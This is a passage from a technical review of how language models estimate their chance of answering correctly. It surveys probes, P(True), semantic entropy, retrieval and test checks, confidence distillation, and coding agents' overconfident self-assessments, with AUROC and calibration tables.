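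Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt instructed them to answer in a fixed format. The questions they answered this way lay at the far negative end of the axis, beyond the questions the models got wrong. This is partly because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction. But that doesn't explain why these questions lie further out than ordinary errors, so the direction probably tracks something close to the model's tendency to abstain. If so, models often answer even when the score is low, and a threshold on the score could stop them.

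### Labels from several attempts

A single graded answer is a noisy label if the deployed model samples its answers. Suppose a model's most probable answer to a question is right but appears in only 30% of attempts, and all its other answers are wrong. Grading the answer from deterministic decoding would label the question a success, although a user would get a wrong answer 70% of the time.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead draw ten answers and use the share of wrong ones as the label, which they call a soft target. They prove that this share is the best unbiased estimate of the true error rate from ten independent attempts. The estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The method resembles Kadavath and colleagues' use of repeated labels for P(IK). If the deployed system always decodes deterministically, the single label is already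 the right target.

They also changed what the probe reads. Instead of one token's activation, it takes a weighted average over all the tokens of the prompt, with weights that it learns:

a_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ exp(q · h_k)

predicted risk = σ(w · Σ a_j h_j + b)

Here h_j is the activation at token j, the first sum runs over all tokens k, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training determines q, w and b. A larger q · h_j gives token j more weight, so the probe can put most of the weight on an obscure name and little on the words around it.

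On five models with up to 9 billion parameters, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86 on SQuAD, 0.66 to 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.59 to 0.75 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Training the probe on soft targets instead of single labels added 0 to 8 points. A linear probe scored between 0.56 and 0.70, but it averaged all tokens equally and used only the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show that learned weights beat a probe on the last token at a well-chosen layer.

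### Whether mathematics is an exception

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained linear probes on mathematics and programming problems. Their results were much better than the trivia probe's on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over three benchmarks, including GSM8K. A classifier based only on which words the problems contained reached 0.64. The average doesn't show the result for GSM8K alone, and another of the three benchmarks has just 30 problems.

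These results are compatible with the GSM8K failure because the experiments differed. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kinds of problems, and did not try to transfer a probe from mathematics to code. They also included models that reason at length before answering, whereas the prompts in *No Answer Needed* asked for just a number with no working, and the models got only 11 to 44% of GSM8K problems right.

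The two studies agree that a model's activations contain some information about success on word problems that a probe trained only on trivia misses. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on GSM8K itself, it classified 65 to 67% of the problems correctly, against about 50% for the trivia direction. Training on the exact task may not be necessary, since P(IK) rose from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K after training on arithmetic, code and story completion as well as trivia. How similar the training questions have to be remains open.

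Longer reasoning makes the prediction harder. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three reasoning settings. From the lowest to the highest, its accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network recovered most of the loss (0.76), so some of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. On another task, predicting the share of successful attempts, the network did far worse than the linear probe at the highest setting. One likely reason for the decline is that the result depends more on what the model works out after reading the question. Another is that a more accurate model leaves fewer failures to train on. Many current models reason at length by default, so the lower figures probably represent them better.

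On the code problems, the probe reached 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved only 14% of them. But the word-based classifier reached 0.86 without access to the model, so most of the probe's success could be achieved from the text of the problem alone.

### How a model might register that it lacks an answer

A probe can find a correlation without showing what the model does with the information. Two studies looked for the mechanism, using methods that break activations into many features, each active on a recognisable kind of text.

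In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active at the end of the name for only one of the two groups. The best ones worked for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers. One is active on known names such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

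These features affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effect seems to work partly through attention, the process by which a model moves information between tokens. The unknown-entity feature reduces attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve the facts.

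In a related small chat model, the team found a second feature that is more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. They left out questions the model declined, so this feature carried information about errors the model went on to make. It is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active on any user request. Features for known entities suppress that group, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger the suppression, and the model declines with an apology.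 When the researchers switched on the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The circuit also suggests why predictions made from the question can fail. A familiar name is good evidence that a model knows something about a person, but weaker evidence that it knows a particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined instead. Recognising the name had apparently switched off the model's default of declining, although it could not recall a paper. The trivia probe made similar errors. One of its most confident mistakes was on the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, which Mistral 7B gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

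Both accounts are incomplete. Ferrando and colleagues had to strengthen features to about twice the size of the model's normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed very strong interventions. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Both studies concern questions about named things, so they don't explain how a probe predicts success on a mathematics problem.

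### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A predictor can anticipate errors without any information about the particular model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, a 2025 paper, separates question-side information, such as the question's subject and type, from model-side information, such as whether the model has the fact needed to answer. Questions about an obscure Olympic event are hard for every model, so a score that only measured obscurity would still have a good AUROC.

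In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to reply yes or no on whether they could answer each question from six benchmarks. If the replies reflected self-knowledge, a model that replied yes should tend to do better on that question than a model that replied no. The correlation was close to zero (0.037 on general-knowledge questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). It vanished among models of similar accuracy, except on one mathematics benchmark, where the models trained to reason often solved the problem before replying and so were no longer predicting.

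Moran and Whiting found that replies from a group of models predicted a model's success better than the model's own replies in six of seven comparisons. They asked a representative model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yes replies as a score. The group's score was the average of one reply from each model in the study. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 with the group's replies and 0.622 with its own.

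This is strong evidence that models' stated confidence doesn't reflect self-knowledge, at least when they can only reply yes or no. The result may not hold for probes, because activations can contain information that a model's statements leave out, as the comparison of probes with stated percentages showed.

The main evidence about probes is their comparison with assessors, and it is mixed. On TriviaQA, where both had trained, an assessor built from decision trees beat the probe for all six models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90 against 0.73 to 0.83. The assessor was a more flexible kind of classifier, so the comparison was not quite even, but it used nothing from inside the model. On most other question sets, the probe was clearly better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own competence that the text lacks.

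That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The assessor's inputs came from a different system, which OpenAI designed to represent the meaning of texts, and they may be a worse basis for transfer. A probe on another language model might have carried over to new questions just as well, because names that are rare in one model's training data are usually rare in another's. The better test is to swap the models and look at questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. These questions make up only about 20% of the data in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations, so the overall AUROC can be good even if the model has no self-knowledge.

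Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with two models of the same size and design but different training data. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's P(IK) averaged 46%, compared with 41% on those that only B got right. B's P(IK) averaged 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. Each model's average was therefore higher on the questions it alone got right, but only by 5 to 7 points. They also trained each model to predict the other's results. B was better than A at predicting B (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting A.

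Lugoloobi and colleagues add that their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on competition problems better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. This shows that difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for people. The result does not establish whether the probe measures what is hard for this model or for language models generally.

This evidence suggests that question-only methods mostly measure how difficult a question is for language models in general, with a small part specific to the model being tested. This is less of a problem for abstention when a system runs a single model, because the system only needs to rank that model's answers by how likely they are to be correct, and general difficulty accounts for much of that ranking. An operator without access to the model's activations may therefore lose little by using an assessor trained on the right kind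 of question, or by asking several other models whether they could answer the question. General difficulty is less useful when a model's knowledge is unusual, for example after specialised training, or when an operator wants to know which of two models should get a question.

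## Detecting an error in a finished answer

After drafting an answer a to question x, a system can estimate q(x, a), the probability that a is correct. The evidence can come from the draft itself, other answers by the same model, or a source outside the model. Reading the draft adds little to the computation needed to write it, while sampling ten more answers multiplies that computation. Consulting an outside source can take little computation, but many questions have no such source.

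### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the cheapest check needs no further generation. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

Adding token log-probabilities penalizes long answers. Suppose a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and a twelve-token answer has 0.9 throughout. The products are similar, at 0.22 and 0.28, although only the short answer contains a doubtful token. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists this method as length-normalized scoring. Converted back into probabilities, the averages are 0.68 and 0.90. Taking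 the lowest token probability separates the two answers further, at 0.3 and 0.9.

All these scores mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between starting the answer with "Paris" and starting it with "The capital". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reduced the problem by scoring only the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that determine whether the answer is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, using the lowest token score as the answer's score gave an AUROC of 0.63 over the full answer and 0.75 over the exact answer tokens. Locating those tokens required an extra short generation from a language model.

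### P(True)

A system can also prompt the model to evaluate its own draft. In the format Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by a question about whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). This takes little extra compute because the model processes the draft once more without generating a new answer.

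In those early experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was close to 50% for typical answers unless the prompt included worked examples. It became more accurate on short-answer tasks when the model was given five of its own answers before judging one of them. This requires generating four extra answers if the draft is one of the five.

Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. A model has trouble judging its own answers because it tends to write what it rates as plausible. The prompt also gives it no new evidence, so a misconception that produced the draft will probably also lead it to rate the draft as correct.

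### Probes on the answer tokens

A probe can sometimes detect an error that the model does not report when asked. Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at different points in the answer and found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens. The table gives AUROC for two small models.

| Questions | Model | P(True) | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
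| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe needs graded answers for training and access to the model's activations. Once trained, it needs only one short extra generation, to locate the answer tokens.

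In another experiment, the team sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored highest. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of trivia question, including those to which the model usually gave the same wrong answer. The activations therefore sometimes contain evidence against an answer that the model keeps giving.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where that evidence comes from in 12 models. They blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to everything after them. This changed the probe's classification of some answers, which they call question-anchored. For the others, which they call answer-anchored, the classification stayed the same, and it changed little even when the model was given the answer without the question. Question-anchored answers were correct more often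 and tended to concern well-known names, while answer-anchored ones tended to concern rarer facts.

Whether an answer is wrong depends on its question. "Columbia" is correct for the capital of South Carolina but wrong for any other state. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question so that a right answer became wrong, the probe's output changed much less often for answer-anchored cases. For rarer facts, then, the probe seems to rely partly on what the model's errors typically look like and less on whether the answer fits the question.

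### Agreement between samples

A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one attempt and incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations. A single answer can look confident, but comparing several answers reveals the inconsistency.

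Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures how far the sampled answers differ in meaning. The system draws several answers, ten in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments, and sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" share a cluster. A language model makes these comparisons. The entropy over the clusters is then

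SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the total probability of the answers in cluster i, rescaled so that the clusters add up to 1. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can replace P(Cᵢ), and it works about as well.

Suppose ten answers to a question about a birthday contain 4 March seven times, 9 October twice and 1 June once. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

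The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. An even split between two dates gives 0.69, which is lower than 0.80 even though each date has only half the samples.

Semantic entropy is 0.80 whether the draft says 4 March or 1 June, because it is a property of the question. It is therefore closer to an estimate of p(x), the chance of success before any draft exists, than of q(x, a), although the system has to write ten answers to compute it. To judge the draft, a system can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 70% for 4 March and 10% for 1 June. These shares are not the probabilities that the dates are right, because the model may often give the same wrong date.

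Clustering can also separate compatible answers by mistake. When a model dated the launch of a British television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in different clusters and flagged a confabulation.

### Errors the model repeats

Sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well each check separated right answers from repeated errors, and from errors that varied between samples. They counted a wrong deterministic answer as a repeated error if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as it. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets.

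| Check | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free method for detecting errors that varied between samples, but its performance fell to about chance or below on repeated errors. It can fall below chance because some correct answers vary a little between samples while repeated errors hardly vary, so the errors look more certain. Among the single-model checks, the probe's performance dropped least, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that activations can contain evidence against a repeated answer.

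Repeated errors may become more important as models improve. On science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of all errors.

A second model helps detect errors because it seldom repeats the same ones as the first. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues passed the draft through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with the weight chosen on other questions. The second model only reads the draft and generates no text.

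Some of the gain comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen checked the 7-billion-parameter one, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe zero weight. A verifier from another family with only 3 billion parameters still raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845, so different training also helps a little. Neither a larger verifier nor a differently trained one removes errors that are common in every model's training data.

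### Recent measurements

Kang and colleagues compared many of these checks on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, the set of school math problems. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. LARS is a separate program trained on the question, the answer and its token probabilities. The probe has no results for GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI does not make that model's activations public.

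| Check | Extra answers | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | none | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
| P(True) | none | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.833 |
| LARS | none | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Probe | none | 0.850 | – | 0.815 | – |
| Semantic entropy | several | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 |
| Web search | none | 0.672 | 0.779 | – | – |

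The two methods trained on graded answers, LARS and the probe, did best here and needed no extra answers. Without graded answers, sampling was worth generating the extra answers for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini, where asking the model directly worked better on both sets. Verbal confidence was the better way to ask on trivia, and P(True) was better on math.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on four tasks and got weaker results. They used three small, old models because they needed models whose errors people had marked by hand. On short questions from Wikipedia, the average AUROC was 0.71 for the probability of the whole answer, 0.68 for semantic entropy and 0.50 for P(True). On longer answers that had to stay within a supplied text, the figures were 0.64, 0.42 and 0.51. Semantic entropy may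 have done badly there because samples of a long answer differ in what they include as well as in what they assert.

Counting the tokens in those longer answers gave an AUROC of 0.69, better than any of the three. Longer answers have more room for unsupported statements. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained at least one, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The token count did little to detect errors among answers of similar length, so an operator should check that a score does more than measure length.

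A method's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another, with a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. Published averages are therefore a poor guide, and an operator has to test candidate checks on the intended task. These averages also come from models well behind current ones.

### Retrieval, tests and proof checkers

Some errors cannot be detected using the model alone. Kang and colleagues give the example of asking how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year, where a model may give the same outdated answer every time. A system with retrieval searches for documents about the draft answer and has a model judge whether they support it. This requires a search and one or two short generations, but no extra answers.

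Retrieval provides better evidence, but the verdict on an answer is usually still an estimate. The web search in Kang and colleagues' comparison did worse than semantic entropy for both models. A search can return the wrong page, and the model can misread the right one. Agnimo and colleagues avoided the search by giving a text-comparison program the Wikipedia page each question came from. On short answers its AUROC was 0.81, compared with about 0.75 for the best score that used no reference text. The program still missed many errors, even with the source text.

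Checks that observe an error, instead of estimating one, exist for a limited range of tasks.

| Task | What can show an error | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | a failed test | inputs that no test covers |
| Solving an equation | putting the solution back in | whether it was the right equation |
| Giving a recorded fact | looking it up in the record | mistakes in the record |
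| Writing a formal proof | a proof checker | whether the formal statement matches the question |

Suppose a model writes a program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year. The program passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 1900, an untested input, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A test for 1900 would expose the error.

Running existing tests takes computing time but no extra generations. If there are no tests, the model can write some in another generation, but they may contain the same mistake as the program. For example, if the model treats every fourth year as a leap year, its test may wrongly count 1900 as one, and the faulty program will pass. A second model can review the code for faults, but its verdict is also only an estimate unless it finds an input on which the program demonstrably fails.

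When a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is proven, whereas passing a test is not conclusive. A rejection shows only that this proof fails. The statement may still be true, and the model's informal answer may still be right, so a system that abstains after every rejection will withhold some correct answers. Checking also requires at least one more generation, and often several, because the model has to write the proof in a formal language.

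Summaries, advice and most open factual questions have no comparable procedure.

### Withholding single claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. When Agnimo and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write long answers on Wikipedia topics, the answers contained 35 claims on average, and the retrieved passages supported about 13 of them. A system that withheld every answer with an unsupported claim would release almost nothing and discard an average of about 13 supported claims per answer.

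A system can instead apply the threshold to each claim. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight true and two false, and each released claim scores 1 if true and −3 if false. Releasing the whole answer scores 8 − 3 × 2 = 2, and withholding it scores 0. If a check passes seven of the true claims and one of the false ones, releasing only those eight scores 7 − 3 = 4.

Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single factual claims and scored each one. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The score for a claim was the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, averaged over its questions. Sampling whole biographies again would not have worked well, since one version might describe a person's family and the next their career.

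The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, or about seven each. With two questions per claim and three answers per question, a seven-claim biography would need 42 short extra answers, besides the generations that split the text and write the questions. Semantic entropy selected true claims better than P(True) when the system kept more than 80% of the claims. Below that, P(True) was slightly better.

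Scores still separate true claims from false ones less well in biographies than in short answers. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, every method had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 on biographies for both models. At that level, enforcing a strict limit on false claims would also remove many true ones.

Removing a claim can also damage what remains. If a system deletes the sentence that names a politician's office, a reader who then sees "She resigned in 1998" can't tell what she resigned from. The method suits biographies and lists, whose claims are mostly independent. In a calculation or a program, one wrong step can invalidate everything that depends on it, so the system has to correct the step or withhold the result instead of just removing the step.

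## Predictions and checks compared on the same tasks

Most AUROC figures for predictions and for checks come from different models and different questions, so they can't be used to tell which method works better. A direct comparison measures one model's confidence before and after it attempts the same task. Seeing a draft never makes an ideal decision-maker's choices worse, so if a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well after the attempt, the model has used the draft badly. This decline is rare in the broadest comparison on short-answer questions, but it occurs in several models on long programming tasks.

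### Seven models before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked two commercial models and five open ones for the percentage chance that their answer to each question would be correct, both before and after they answered. The questions came from nine sets covering facts, logic and mathematics. For the first estimate, Kale told the models not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about the number of steps and the ways they could fail. The models then answered with deterministic decoding and gave the second estimate. The table gives the AUROC for each estimate.

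| Model | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
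| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

AUROC rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, but the median change was only 0.04. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, meeting a strict risk target with a score whose AUROC was 0.71 required discarding about half of the right answers, and only two of the scores taken after the answer have an AUROC above 0.71. ECE fell in 19 comparisons, most of all for Mistral Nemo on factual questions (from 0.47 to 0.31), but it was still at least 0.22 for every open model in every domain.

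Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the largest gain, on mathematics, and the only loss, on logic. *Beyond Calibration*, a later paper by Kale, gives 95% intervals for these figures. On mathematics, the interval is 0.41 to 0.59 before the answer and 0.71 to 0.88 after it, so the gain is almost certainly real. On logic, the intervals overlap (0.71 to 0.82 before and 0.65 to 0.74 after), so the loss may be due to chance.

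The two papers are not fully consistent. *Beyond Calibration* reports the same AUROC values for the two commercial models but attributes them to one question set per domain, so those two rows may rest on three sets instead of nine. It also reports that Claude's ECE on logic rose from 0.34 before answering to 0.47 after, while the earlier paper reports a fall from 0.34 to 0.27. It is therefore unclear whether answering improved Claude's calibration on logic puzzles.

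### Predicting what the finished answer would show

In Kale's experiments, a check took 2.2 to 2.5 times the computation of a prediction, including the answer it needs. Kale's distillation method tries to get some of the benefit of a check at the cost of a prediction. It works on open models, in four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt that asks for confidence in advance, and Kale records its activations at the last token. The model then answers, reads the prompt that asks for confidence afterwards, and Kale records its activations again.
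2. A program marks the answers. Kale trains a linear probe on the later activations to predict whether each answer is right. The probe's output t, a probability between 0 and 1, is the "teacher" confidence.
3. Kale trains a second linear predictor on the earlier activations to reproduce t. If its output is ĉ, training minimises Σ (ĉ − t)² over the questions.
4. In use, only the second predictor runs. It needs the question but no answer.

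The second predictor learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of from correct/incorrect labels. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly, one reliably and one by a lucky guess. An ordinary probe on the question would learn from two identical labels. The teacher might give 0.95 to the first answer and 0.55 to the second, so the predictor learns that questions like the second are risky. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's soft targets provide similar information, but they need ten answers to each question, while distillation needs one.

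Decoding was deterministic, so the earlier activations could in principle yield all the information the teacher uses. The experiment measures how much of that information a linear predictor can extract. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five open models.

| Domain | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
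| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On these averages, distillation recovers 58% of the difference between the two probes on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps from calculating the recovery for each model and then averaging. Distillation improved calibration on factual questions by a similar amount, with an ECE of 0.161 for the ordinary early probe, 0.133 for the distilled predictor and 0.104 for the late probe.

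Kale used logistic regression for the ordinary probes and ridge regression for the distilled predictor, but this difference alone probably did not produce the gain. On factual questions, ridge regression had an ECE of 0.220 when trained directly on marked answers, compared with 0.121 when trained to learn from the teacher.

The claim that distillation needs little data is less well supported. With 25 training examples, the distilled predictor was better calibrated than an early probe trained on 25 marked answers. But its teacher was trained on the full set of roughly 1,000 marked answers, so an operator would still have to mark that many. A predictor distilled in one domain was also of little use in another, where its ECE was between 0.56 and 0.63.

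### Reviewing a finished patch

Checking looks less effective on software tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which a coding agent (a model that reads files and runs commands over many steps) has to fix or extend an existing program. The required changes average 107 lines in about four files.

A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. For the prediction, it had the task description and could read the program's files. For the check, it also saw the finished patch, the coding agent's proposed changes. It could not run code in either case. A third prompt, also used after the patch was complete, told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives AUROC, with ECE in brackets.

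| Model | Tasks solved | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 (0.35) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.55 (0.30) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 (0.38) | 0.55 (0.37) | 0.64 (0.24) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 (0.77) | 0.51 (0.66) | 0.57 (0.53) |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the patch than in an ordinary review of it, but the differences are too small to establish that seeing the patch does harm. GPT's 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after, and Claude's is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences go in the same direction, but three independent comparisons would agree in direction a quarter of the time even if seeing the patch made no difference. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch did not visibly improve the rankings.

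Even that is a poor result for checking, because only a reviewer who sees the patch could tell an agent's good attempts at a task from its bad ones. Finlay and colleagues train a model to give two estimates that reflect this difference. The first is trained to match the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and the second to match the correctness of the one answer it gave. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this training cut ECE on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that trained a single estimate. Kaddour and colleagues prompted their reviewers but did not train them for either task.

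The reviewers' main fault was overconfidence. Their estimates of success after seeing the patches averaged 73% for GPT, 61% for Claude and 77% for Gemini, about two to three and a half times the actual success rates. Gemini's predictions before the work averaged 99%, so they were almost useless for ranking the tasks. Ordinary reviews gave at least 70% confidence to 72% of the patches that failed, so an operator who released patches at that threshold would have released most of the bad ones.

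### Doubt in the middle of a task

Estimating the chance of success partway through a task could allow a hopeless attempt to be stopped early. Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. Average confidence fell from each point to the next, from 67% to 63% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 80% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 37% to 17% for Claude.

Falling confidence is useful only if it falls mostly on the tasks that will fail. Average confidence on later successes and later failures stayed within 5 percentage points. Claude's confidence dropped more on the tasks it went on to solve (by 46 percentage points) than on those it failed (by 38). Stopping Claude whenever its estimate was below 50% would have ended most of its tasks by the last of the three points, successful and unsuccessful alike. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from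 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second points and stayed there.

### What the bug-finding prompt changed

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models. In one task, a patch that was supposed to make an identifier appear in search results on Open Library, an online catalogue of books, failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, noticed that a later function left the new field out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

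When most patches fail, subtracting 15 points from every estimate can also lower ECE, without separating good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the prompt lowered confidence on working and failing patches separately. For GPT, confidence fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed, practically the same amount.

Recalibrating GPT's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed frequency of success, reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. For GPT, then, the prompt had no advantage over this simple correction. But the correction doesn't change how the patches are ranked, and with an AUROC of 0.58 the corrected estimates probably all lie fairly close to 35%. A system with a threshold of 50% would then withhold nearly every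 patch, including the third that work.

For the other two models, the prompt seems to have added information. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5, though neither model's gap between failures and successes is statistically significant. The bug-finding reviewers took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than from the instruction to look for bugs.

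### Confidence after every step

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran a larger test with 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real software problems. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. Unlike the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, these agents judged their own work and could run code.

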